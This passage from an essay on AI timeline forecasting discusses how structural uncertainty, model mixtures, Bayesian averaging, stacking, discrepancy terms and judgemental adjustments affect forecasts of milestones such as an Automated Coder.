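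Correlations between inputs are also part of a model's structure, and leaving them out can make the distribution too narrow or too wide. The small model draws the doubling time and the number of doublings independently. But a measure that exaggerates progress would probably double quickly and need more doublings to reach the milestone, which would make the two inputs negatively correlated. A correlation of −0.5 between their logarithms narrows the 80% interval to between 3.5 and 7.1 years, while a correlation of +0.5 widens it to between 2.9 and 8.7 years.

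### Averaging good forecasts makes them too wide

A forecast can be narrower than a mixture without being too narrow, because the mixture might be too wide. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) prove in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that averaging different forecasts whose widths were already right always produces a mixture that is too wide.

Their proof uses the percentile where each outcome falls in the forecast distribution. If a forecaster's distributions have the right width and shape, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 over many forecasts. If the distributions are too narrow, too many outcomes fall near the ends. An outcome's percentile in a mixture is the weighted average of its percentiles in the member distributions, so the mixture's percentiles cluster closer to the middle. Averaging therefore helps when the members are too narrow, but otherwise makes the forecast too wide.

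For example, suppose two forecasters are predicting the sum of two independent numbers, and each knows a different one of the numbers. Each gives calibrated 80% intervals for the sum. An equal mixture of their distributions has 80% intervals that contain the answer 96% of the time. If they had shared what they knew, they could have given the exact answer.

Gneiting and Ranjan think this tendency to add width helps explain why averaging works so well in practice, since the forecasts that people average are often too narrow. AI timeline models are probably too narrow as well, given the record of forecasts in other fields. But a critic can't prove this by showing that a mixture of the models is wider than each of them. The mixture would be wider even if every model were perfectly calibrated, as long as their means were far enough apart.

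### Can wide input ranges stand in for missing equations?

A modeller who distrusts her equations can keep them and widen the ranges of her inputs until the output seems uncertain enough. Cotra described doing something like this when she answered questions about the biological anchors model. One person asked whether she worried more about specific errors in her assumptions or about the general difficulty of forecasting, which makes it likely that some unknown consideration will upset the result.

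Cotra said she spent most of her effort on specific errors, because they usually show which way to move the estimate. General doubt is harder to use. It is a reason to spread the probability more widely, but that puts more probability on transformative AI arriving very soon, and predictions that something extraordinary is about to happen have a bad track record. The questioner suggested spreading the probability out but putting more of it on late dates. Cotra agreed that this was fair, and said she often made her distributions wider than felt reasonable to her.

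The questioner was still concerned that Cotra was looking where it was easy to look instead of where the answer might be. The questioner argued that if unknown unknowns affect the distribution, a modeller should include them or at least say openly that she hasn't, but granted that Cotra had said she left them out.

If a modeller doesn't know which way her equations are wrong, widening the distribution is better than leaving it alone. This worked for Farmer and Lafond, who could set the width from more than 6,000 past errors. But missing structures tend to push dates in particular directions. A ceiling on progress adds probability to late dates or to "never", while a research feedback loop adds it to early dates.

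Suppose a model gives a bell curve for the wait until some milestone, with a mean of 15 years and a standard deviation of 4. Three forecasters each think the equations may be wrong, and each raises the standard deviation to 6 years. The first widens the input ranges. The second gives 20% weight to a feedback loop that produces the milestone in about 3 years, and the third gives 20% to a slowdown that delays it to about 27. (Both alternatives have a standard deviation of one year.)

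| Change to the forecast | Mean wait | Standard deviation | Chance within 5 years | Chance of more than 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 years | 4 years | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Wider input ranges | 15 years | 6 years | 5% | 5% |
| 20% weight on a feedback loop | 12.6 years | 6 years | 20% | 0.5% |
| 20% weight on a slowdown | 17.4 years | 6 years | 0.5% | 20% |

The three revised forecasts have the same variance, but the chance of arrival within five years ranges from 0.5% to 20%, so the standard deviation alone would be almost useless to someone deciding how urgently to prepare. Knowing the mean as well would not be enough, because a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the feedback mixture gives only a 10% chance of arrival within five years.

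Widening an input can also move the centre of the forecast, even if the modeller only meant to add spread. Suppose the milestone needs ten orders of magnitude more effective compute, which grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so the wait is 20 years. If the modeller instead makes growth of 0.25 and 0.75 equally likely, the average growth rate is unchanged, but the waits are 40 and 13.3 years and their average is 26.7. The average wait rises because the model divides by the growth rate, so lowering the rate adds more years than raising it by the same amount removes. This delay comes from the form of the equation, and it would be in the wrong direction if the missing structure were a feedback loop that speeds up growth.

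A wide range also doesn't show why the modeller was uncertain. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theoretical models or values. A reader who sees a requirement spanning ten orders of magnitude can't tell whether the modeller was unsure of a measurement or suspected that the whole calculation was misconceived.

### Changing the structure moves the centre

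Two essays by Alex Bates, who writes as Froolow, show how varying a model's inputs and varying its structure can each change its answer. Both estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, not the date when AI will reach a milestone. The first assumes that advanced AI will arrive, and the second uses timelines as an input. Their percentages are therefore not direct evidence about timelines.

The first essay won one of the third prizes in Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI essay contest (Coefficient Giving, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). It uses a model by Joseph Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires six steps. For example, people must have strong incentives to build the dangerous kind of AI, making it safe must be hard, and its attempts to gain power must succeed on a huge scale. The risk is the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the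 earlier steps.

Bates asked 42 people for their estimates and then ran 5,000 simulations. Each simulation picked one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another's for the second, and so on. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, because one low answer is enough to make the product of all the steps small. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, compared with 18.7% when uncertainty was left out.

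That drop depends heavily on two choices besides the input values. One is which kind of average to use. The 1.6% is a geometric average of the odds, while the ordinary average of the simulated risks was about 9.6%. A commenter who worked for the foundation that first prompted the essay argued that the ordinary average is the right one for deciding how to bet or spend money. That seems correct, because if a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the chance of disaster is 25%.

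The other choice was to shuffle the answers, which treats a person's pessimism about one step as unrelated to their pessimism about the next. In a commenter's extreme example, one person puts all six steps at 10% and another puts them all at 99%. The average risk is 47% if each person's answers stay together, but 2.6% if the simulation picks a person at random for every step. The effect was smaller in the real survey, where multiplying each respondent's own answers gave an ordinary average of 17.3% and shuffling them reduced the risk by almost half. Bates accepted that this was the method's main weakness but didn't think it invalidated the approach, given how uncertain the estimates already were.

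As with the box of double-yolked eggs, the problem was whether to multiply the probabilities as if they were independent. The essay was meant to vary only the parameters, but it also made the structural assumption that the probabilities were independent, which shifted the centre of the distribution.

Bates deliberately changed the structure in the second essay. A chain of steps doesn't include timing, so it can't represent the possibility that researchers solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, before a catastrophe. The new version models which comes first, an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment or a disaster unrelated to AI. To isolate the effect of structure, Bates fixed the probability of each step at its survey average and varied only the dates.

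This reduced the estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. The respondents' median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median date for alignment was 2060. A model that used only these medians would always have alignment arrive a few years too late, although about a fifth of respondents expected it to come first. Delaying the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk. Part of this reduction came from simulations in which another disaster happened before AI could cause one.

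### Every step required, or any route sufficient

Bates's critics thought both essays started from a structure that biased the answer. Erik Jenner, commenting on the first, argued that a model in which every step must occur tends to give low risk estimates, especially when many respondents choose middling probabilities because anything else feels overconfident. Jenner expected a model with many separate routes to catastrophe to give a much higher answer, which would be "just as bad". In another discussion, Jenner added that splitting a claim into different steps can produce almost any result, because people aren't consistent about which probabilities sound reasonable.

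If catastrophe needs six things to go wrong and each has a 60% chance, the risk is 4.7%, but if safety needs six things to go right with the same chance each, the risk is 95.3%. Using wider ranges for the steps' probabilities would not make the two models agree. If the ranges are independent and keep the same averages, widening them tends to lower the median risk in the first model and raise it in the second.

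Bates thought "bias" was the wrong word for this kind of criticism, since the critics' real complaint was that the chain described a different world from ours. Bates replied that people who believed in many routes to catastrophe should publish their own model. That request is reasonable, but it doesn't support the 1.6% figure, because the lack of a published alternative doesn't justify giving the chain all the weight.

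Grossi (2025) makes a related argument in *What are the odds?* about a model of how humanity might survive AI, in which several layers of protection would have to fail. Someone with no reason to favour any particular probabilities, Grossi argues, should arrive at a higher risk than one might first think after accounting for the relations between the layers. Bates's structural change lowered the risk, so adding structure can move the estimate in either direction.

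Timelines have the same ambiguity. Suppose two independent developments each take 10 years on average, with a standard deviation of 4 years. If transformative AI needs both, it arrives with the later one, after 12.3 years on average. If either is enough, the average is 7.7 years. The standard deviation is 3.3 years in both cases, which is less than for either development alone. Choosing the wrong structure therefore shifts the average forecast by about four and a half years without changing its width, so checking whether the interval looks wide enough would not reveal the mistake.

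### What must an alternative offer?

A critic who says a forecast is too narrow because it leaves out structure can demand only a limited change once they state how much weight the alternative model deserves. An alternative with weight *w* changes the probability of any outcome by *w* times the difference between the two models' probabilities, so never by more than *w*. To raise the chance of arrival within five years from 1% to 20%, a critic must put at least 19% weight on alternatives, even if those alternatives make arrival certain. If the critic states no weight and treats unmodelled structure as always a reason for more width, a defender of the forecast may reasonably say that the criticism can never be satisfied.

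The standard deviation has no such limit. Giving 1% weight to a model whose average wait is a thousand years longer raises the standard deviation of the 15-year forecast from 4 years to about 100, but moves the upper end of its 80% interval by less than three months. Structural doubt can therefore justify any width if width is measured by the standard deviation, but not if it is measured by a credible interval.

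To be given weight, an alternative should be definite enough to produce dates, or a forecast of "never", and its forecast has to differ from the existing model's or including it makes no practical difference. It should also fit past data about as well as the existing model does. Moss's curves all passed that test, so fit alone can't be enough. An alternative also needs some mechanism that would make it true, such as a shortage of chips for a slowdown or AI-assisted research for an acceleration. A ceiling placed just above the latest measurement, with no explanation of what would stop progress there, deserves very little weight.

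Ideally, an alternative model also predicts something that people can observe before the milestone, so that its weight can change. Sarma and colleagues suggest signs that would call for revising the assumptions behind long timelines, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. A model with a low ceiling would give such events a low probability. Suppose an alternative begins with 10% weight and gives the observed data half the probability that the main model does. Its weight falls to 5.3%, and to 1.4% after three such results in total, if they are independent. Successful predictions would raise its weight in the same way.

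Structures that nobody has thought of can't meet any of these conditions. Other reasons for a wide distribution don't depend on these structures. In *Broad Timelines*, for example, Ord (2026) argues for one from lasting disagreement between experts. A modeller who wants to allow for unknown structures directly can set aside some probability for them, as Cotra did with her 10% reserve. That figure is a guess, but readers can see how large it is and which way it moves the forecast. They can't see either when the modeller expresses the same doubt by widening the range for some input.

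## How can structural uncertainty be put into the numbers?

One way to include structural uncertainty is to use a weighted mixture of several models. AI Futures Project began using such a mixture for the Automated Coder in August 2026.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The project's December 2025 model used one trend, METR's time horizon, to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) kept that method but added two other ways of estimating the requirement, because the method's threshold and the shape of its trend are so uncertain.

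| Method | What the forecasters extrapolate | What they have to guess about the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | The speedup AI gives engineers, minus one | The speedup at which a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI |
| Revenue | The leading AI company's yearly revenue | That company's revenue when the Automated Coder arrives |
| Time horizon | METR's trend | The horizon at which AI can replace the engineers |

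The simple version of the uplift method gives May 2028 with Kokotajlo's median inputs. It assumes that the speedup minus one doubles every five months until the speedup itself is twentyfold. If *u* is today's speedup, then

months to wait = 5 × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's value for *u* is 2, but the evidence for it is poor. A METR study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff survey in April gave 4. The formula gives a wait of 44 months if *u* is 1.04, 21 months if it is 2 and 13 months if it is 4. The required speedup matters much less, since using the full model's median of 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months.

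For the revenue method, the forecasters fitted a curve in which revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but they expected a slowdown and used median growth of five- to sevenfold a year. At that pace, a tenfold error in the revenue they associate with the milestone moves the forecast date by 14 to 17 months.

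Readers of the AI Futures Project blog questioned both new methods. They argued that revenue could keep rising because of wider adoption or generous financing, without any improvement in capability, and that an AI that makes human programmers very fast may still be unable to work without them. One reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so the speedup reasonably indicates how close it is to doing the whole job. That is plausible, but it is a structural assumption that no range for *u* covers.

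Each forecaster sets their own weights for the three methods, and the model averages the resulting distributions. The team gives uplift the most weight because its value at the milestone is clearer and its growth is closer to exponential. According to website figures that one reader quoted, Kokotajlo gives uplift a weight of 49.9%, and revenue and time horizons share the rest. The table shows the distribution from his uplift method alone, followed by each forecaster's all-things-considered forecast, which is the model's output adjusted by judgement.

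| Forecast for the Automated Coder | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, uplift method alone | November 2026 | October 2027 | May 2031 |
| Kokotajlo, final | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead, final | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland, final | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's favourite structure, uplift, gives an 80% interval four and a half years wide. After he added two more structures and made his adjustments, his final interval was narrower, at three and a quarter years.

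The forecasters differ far more from one another. All three use the same model and have seen much the same evidence, yet the dates by which they give an Automated Coder a 90% chance of having arrived span four decades. Someone who gave their forecasts equal weight would put the chance of it arriving after April 2030 at about a third, while Kokotajlo puts it at 10%. All the forecasts assume that developers move as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out government intervention and deliberate pauses.

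### Does agreement between the methods justify more confidence?

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods "gave basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the dates. He took the agreement as some reason to be more confident, so he made his final distribution slightly narrower than the model's.

This argument has some merit, because the methods draw on staff surveys, company revenue and timed tasks, which are quite different kinds of evidence. If Kokotajlo had badly misjudged the revenue needed, for example, the revenue method would probably have given a noticeably different date.

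But one person chose all the inputs, and he already had a date in mind. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April. A forecaster who expects full coding automation in 2028 may well choose a required speedup or revenue that fits that date. AI Futures Project acknowledges that the team might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. The forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, although Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs.

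The three methods also have most of their model in common. Each method sets only the level of capability that the Automated Coder requires. The same equations for computation, staff and research then determine when a company reaches that level, so if those equations make progress too slow, all three dates will be too late.

As with the compute-based models, errors that the methods share don't make them disagree. Three methods with individual errors of about one year will disagree by the same amount whether their common error is zero or five years. The average of their dates would be off by about seven months in the first case and five years in the second. Agreement is therefore evidence that the individual errors are small, but it provides no evidence about the common error.

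Evidence about the equations that the three methods share arrived within three months. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's report on Anthropic implied AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by then. The shared equations determine that effect, so the three methods could agree closely while all being wrong about it. METR's estimate is rough, but the forecasting team still changed its predictions considerably. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

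Kokotajlo also cited the comparison with the AI 2027 scenario, but its result depends on how one averages the measurements. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the scenario in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Averages over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, while individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Depending on the figure used, the date for full coding automation falls anywhere from spring 2027 to spring 2028, so this method will often agree with others.

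### Letting data choose the weights

Statisticians have two standard ways of getting weights from data instead of opinion. Bayesian model averaging starts with a prior weight πᵢ for each model *i* and updates it:

new weight = πᵢLᵢ / Σⱼ πⱼLⱼ

Lᵢ is the probability of the observed data under model *i*, averaged over the ranges of the model's inputs. The forecast is the mixture of the models with the new weights. If the data are equally probable under every model, the L's cancel and the new weights equal the old ones.

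This is close to the case of time horizons, where Moss's four curves predicted the left-out results about equally well. Suppose one forecaster gives 80% to an accelerating curve and another gives it 20%, and the data are one and a half times as probable if growth is accelerating as if it isn't. Their weights become 86% and 27%. They disagree almost as much as before, and their forecasts still depend mostly on their initial weights.

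The weights also depend on input ranges that may have been chosen casually. If a modeller doubles the width of an input's range and none of the added values fit the data, Lᵢ falls by half, even though the model's best curves fit just as well as before.

Bayesian averaging also assumes that one model on the list is true. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to the model closest to the data, even if every model is wrong. Stacking avoids this by choosing the weights that would have made the mixture itself predict best. It chooses weights wᵢ, which add up to one, to maximise

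Σₖ log( Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(yₖ) )

Here pᵢ(yₖ) is the probability that model *i* gave to observation *k* when that observation was left out of the fitting.

Suppose model A gave a probability of 0.5 to six of ten outcomes and 0.1 to the other four, while model B did the reverse. With equal prior weights, Bayesian averaging gives A a weight of 96%. Stacking gives it 65%, because B predicts better in the four cases where A does poorly. With a hundred outcomes in the same proportions, Bayesian averaging would give B almost no weight, while stacking would still give A 65%.

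Stacking needs many past outcomes of the kind being forecast, and there are none for the Automated Coder. A forecaster could instead stack the models on how well they predict next quarter's time horizons, but curves that reach the milestone years apart make nearly the same predictions over a quarter. The weights that work best over three months may also work poorly over five years.

Weights become more informative when the models disagree about something people can measure soon. Suppose that in August a model with stronger research feedback had a weight of 10% and gave a 20% chance to the effect that METR's report implied, while the main model gave it 4%. That one result would raise the alternative model's weight to 36%.

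In November, Lifland and colleagues updated their model in a similar way, keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. This gave a median date of February 2027 for AI that could replace all the human researchers, while a simpler extrapolation gave July or September. When they also required AI's contribution in May to have been a factor of 1.2, the date moved later again because this implied slower growth.

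Filtering changes the weights on input values, but every remaining simulation still uses the old equations. When so few simulations remain, the result also depends on the tails of the input ranges, where modellers usually have the least evidence. The team looked for reasons the model had been wrong, including poor inputs and poor equations, but reached no firm conclusion.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out another assumption that filtering leaves unchanged. The model treats the step from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything as another research milestone. People who expect long timelines often dispute this, because AI may need data from other fields that better research can't quickly provide. METR studied only AI research, so its results are not evidence for either view. If this step is the bottleneck, simulations selected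 to match those results will still be far too confident about the later milestone.

### A curve that can take several shapes

Instead of weighting separate models, a modeller can use one equation that contains them all, as AI Futures Project did for the time horizon trend. METR (2026) used the same approach when estimating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. The simplest version of its equation is

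research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

β is the share of time that researchers spend on coding. METR also tried the slightly more general constant elasticity of substitution function.

Suppose coding takes half the time and AI speeds up nothing else. If AI makes coding four times as fast, the simple equation gives a research speedup of 2, and the general one gives 1.8 when the substitution parameter ρ is −0.5. They give 4.5 and 2.7 respectively at a twentyfold coding speedup, which is roughly Kokotajlo's level for an Automated Coder. Measurements taken while AI speeds up coding fourfold would barely distinguish the two equations, so the modeller still has to choose the range for ρ by judgement.

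A modeller can easily miss fixed assumptions in a flexible equation. In AI Futures Project's model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve in capability, with a ceiling above 100%. The project chose this ceiling because one of exactly 100% would always leave some tasks that people do better, but the choice also guarantees that AI with enough capability can do all coding. If the ceiling were instead drawn from a range that extended below 100%, some simulations would never reach the milestone. The modeller would have to decide how much probability to put below 100%, which is the same judgement as choosing a weight for a model with a plateau.

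### Adding an error term

Kennedy and O'Hagan's approach doesn't require a specific alternative model. The modeller adds what they called model inadequacy to the equations as an uncertain discrepancy term:

observation = model + discrepancy + measurement error

A modeler can estimate the discrepancy between a model and reality from past differences between the model's output and observations, then include the uncertainty about it in the forecast. This requires assuming how the discrepancy behaves beyond the data.

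Suppose time horizons double every 3.6 months and the milestone is ten doublings, or three years, away. The modeller thinks the trend could be off by about one doubling after a year. If each year's error is independent, the typical error after three years is 1.7 doublings, or about six months. If the same error repeats every year, the typical error is three doublings, or about eleven months. Past data may cover too short a period to show which assumption is right, so a modeller who adds a discrepancy term to avoid a structural choice may still have to make one.

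The discrepancy may also be large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with those that companies reported for their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Each gap is a little over five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if a doubling takes 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from general capability scores and the companies' tasks were messier.

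Naam also found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon had lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. A constant correction would then be too small. But a steadily growing gap looks the same as a longer doubling time, and a few months of data are not enough to tell whether the modeller should change the error term or the growth rate.

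### Using past errors to set the width

A modeller with enough old forecasts can use their errors to set the width of a new forecast's range, without knowing what caused those errors. Farmer and Lafond did this with the costs of 53 technologies. AI forecasters are beginning to build such a record. The survey organisation AI Digest collected predictions for 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares them with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts by several groups against 18 months of progress.

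Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Errors like these mostly go in one direction, so widening an interval equally on both sides is a poor way to correct them. Suppose past forecasts were six months too late on average, with a standard deviation of three months. A modeller could move her date six months earlier and use an 80% interval of about four months on either side. If she keeps the old date and widens the interval to match the total error, she needs nearly nine months on either side, and half of her probability still falls after the old date.

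But moving the date helps only if the errors continue in the same direction. All of Todd's cases come from one period, when the same burst of progress surprised most forecasters at once, so they provide far fewer independent tests than there are predictions. The AI 2027 scenario erred the other way, predicting faster progress than happened. Someone correcting for that record alone would have moved the next forecast to a later date.

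### Adjusting the output by judgement

Lifland has repeatedly accounted for structural uncertainty in his forecasts by adjusting the model's dates. The AI 2027 model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he expected unknown problems to cause delays. In December 2025, according to AI Futures Project, he adjusted the new model's dates for the Automated Coder, moving the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90% date from 2062 to 2085. He did this to allow for unknown mistakes and limitations, and for possible data shortages, which the model doesn't treat separately.

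By August 2026, Lifland thought 2030 had turned out to be a better estimate than December 2028. He was still moving the model's dates later, but by less because the new model was better tested. The November forecast makes his earlier adjustment look worse, because if AI can replace all human researchers in 2027, it can presumably replace the programmers by then too. Both old dates would then be too late, 2030 by more. Lifland had judged his adjustment by comparing one forecast with another, so his conclusion could reverse as soon as the later forecast changed.

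Halstead's adjustment is easier to examine because it comes with probabilities. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%.

Suppose there is a chance *w* that the model is wrong in a way that delays the milestone past both dates, and that the model's probabilities are right otherwise. Then

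adjusted probability = (1 − w) × model probability

Lowering 70% to 60% requires a *w* of about 14%, and lowering 90% to 80% requires about 11%. A single weight of 12.5% would give 61% and 79%, almost exactly Halstead's numbers. The adjustment is therefore equivalent to a mixture that gives an unspecified slow structure a weight of about one in eight, similar to Cotra's 10% reserve. Stating the weight gives readers a specific number to dispute. Unlike Cotra's reserve, the slow structure doesn't rule out arrival this century, only arrival by 2050, Halstead's 90% date.

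The adjustment is a net figure. Halstead's reasons for a later date included unknown problems and the possibility that AI's reasoning and reliability improve more slowly than its technical skill. Reasons for an earlier date included higher spending by AI companies than the model assumed.

For the period after coding is automated, Halstead wrote the adjustments into the simulation. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, which could prevent a very slow transition, so Halstead added a randomly drawn limit on the length of the next stage, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years and no limit. A stage that originally took 20 years would now take 9.25 years on average. Halstead also added a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for unknown steps that can't happen in parallel. The numbers are guesses, but anyone with the code can change or remove each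 one. The concern about missing steps was reasonable, since AI Futures Project had recently noticed that its model left out the time needed to retrain AI with new algorithms.

Judgement can account for things that nobody has put into an equation, but it gives no protection against the forecaster's biases. The same person often chooses the inputs and then adjusts the output, and may count the same worry twice. An explicit rule could limit this. Jackisch (2026), in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, proposes that intelligence analysts start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. They may then depart from it only as far as their confidence in the evidence allows. A simple rule of this kind is

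final probability = base rate + c × (own estimate − base rate)

with *c* between 0 and 1. For a base rate of 10%, an own estimate of 70% and a confidence of 0.5, the result is 40%. For AI timelines, the difficulty is choosing the base rate, because people disagree about which past events are similar.

### Reporting a range of probabilities

Every method so far produces one probability for each date. Some critics think this is more precise than anyone's evidence justifies. They argue that a forecaster with no reason to prefer a median of 40 years to one of 50 should keep both. She would report every distribution she finds reasonable, along with the lowest and highest probability they give for each event.

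In the August forecasts, for example, Lifland gives a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, Halstead gives 60% and Kokotajlo gives a little under 90%. The average is about 66%, which a reader might mistake for a figure that all three accept. Reporting a range of 50% to 90% shows the disagreement and avoids having to decide how much weight each forecaster deserves.

The main objection to giving a range of probabilities is that people have to act, and a range may not be enough to decide what to do. Suppose a precaution is worthwhile only if the chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 is above some threshold. A range of 50% to 90% justifies the precaution if the threshold is 30%, but is inconclusive if the threshold is 70%. People then need another rule, such as preparing for the worst case, and that rule may affect the decision more than the evidence does.

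A forecaster who gives a range also has to decide where it ends. If she can't decide between 40 and 50 years, she may be just as unsure whether the range should end at 50 or 55. If she includes a model with a plateau that gives almost no chance of arrival by 2030, her range becomes 0% to 90%, however implausible she finds that model. To prevent this, she needs a rule for excluding structures she thinks are too unlikely, so she still has to judge their plausibility.

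A range therefore works best alongside a single distribution. People can use the distribution to make a decision, and the range to see how much that decision depends on which forecaster or model they trust.

### What modellers could publish

The most useful step would be to publish the distribution from each structure separately, with its weight and every later adjustment, so that readers could apply their own weights. Lifland and colleagues already let visitors to their website switch between the three methods for the Automated Coder. But those methods share most of their equations, so readers would also need results from versions that change a shared assumption, such as how AI affects research.

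Modellers could then state the structural share of the uncertainty. For an event that either happens by some date or doesn't, Draper's variance formula becomes

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + average of (pᵢ − p)²

where pᵢ is the probability from structure *i*, *p* is their average, and both averages use the models' weights. The last term is the disagreement between structures. This version works even if some structures say the milestone will never arrive, which makes the variance of the date itself meaningless.

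If bell curves approximate Moss's results, the probability of reaching a 125-year time horizon by the end of 2030 is practically zero under the linear and saturating curves, about 70% under the power law and 88% under the quadratic. With equal weights, the average is 40%. The total variance is 0.24, of which 0.16 comes from differences between the curves, so the structural share is about two-thirds. The average alone does not show whether the curves give similar probabilities or very different ones.

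A list of the assumptions that every simulation shares would show what this share leaves out. For the AI Futures Project's model, the list would include the ceiling above 100% and the step that Tadepalli disputes. Such a list would also help outsiders do the validation that Sarma and colleagues call for.

Modellers who want to cite agreement between methods could have different people choose each method's inputs and record them before anyone calculates a date. They could also publish each structure's predictions for the next six or twelve months, including time horizons, revenue and AI's effect on the pace of research. AI Futures Project's August model already gave a probability for that last effect, so the group could recognise METR's result as a surprise. With a published probability from each structure, readers could also have used the result to update the weights on the structures.
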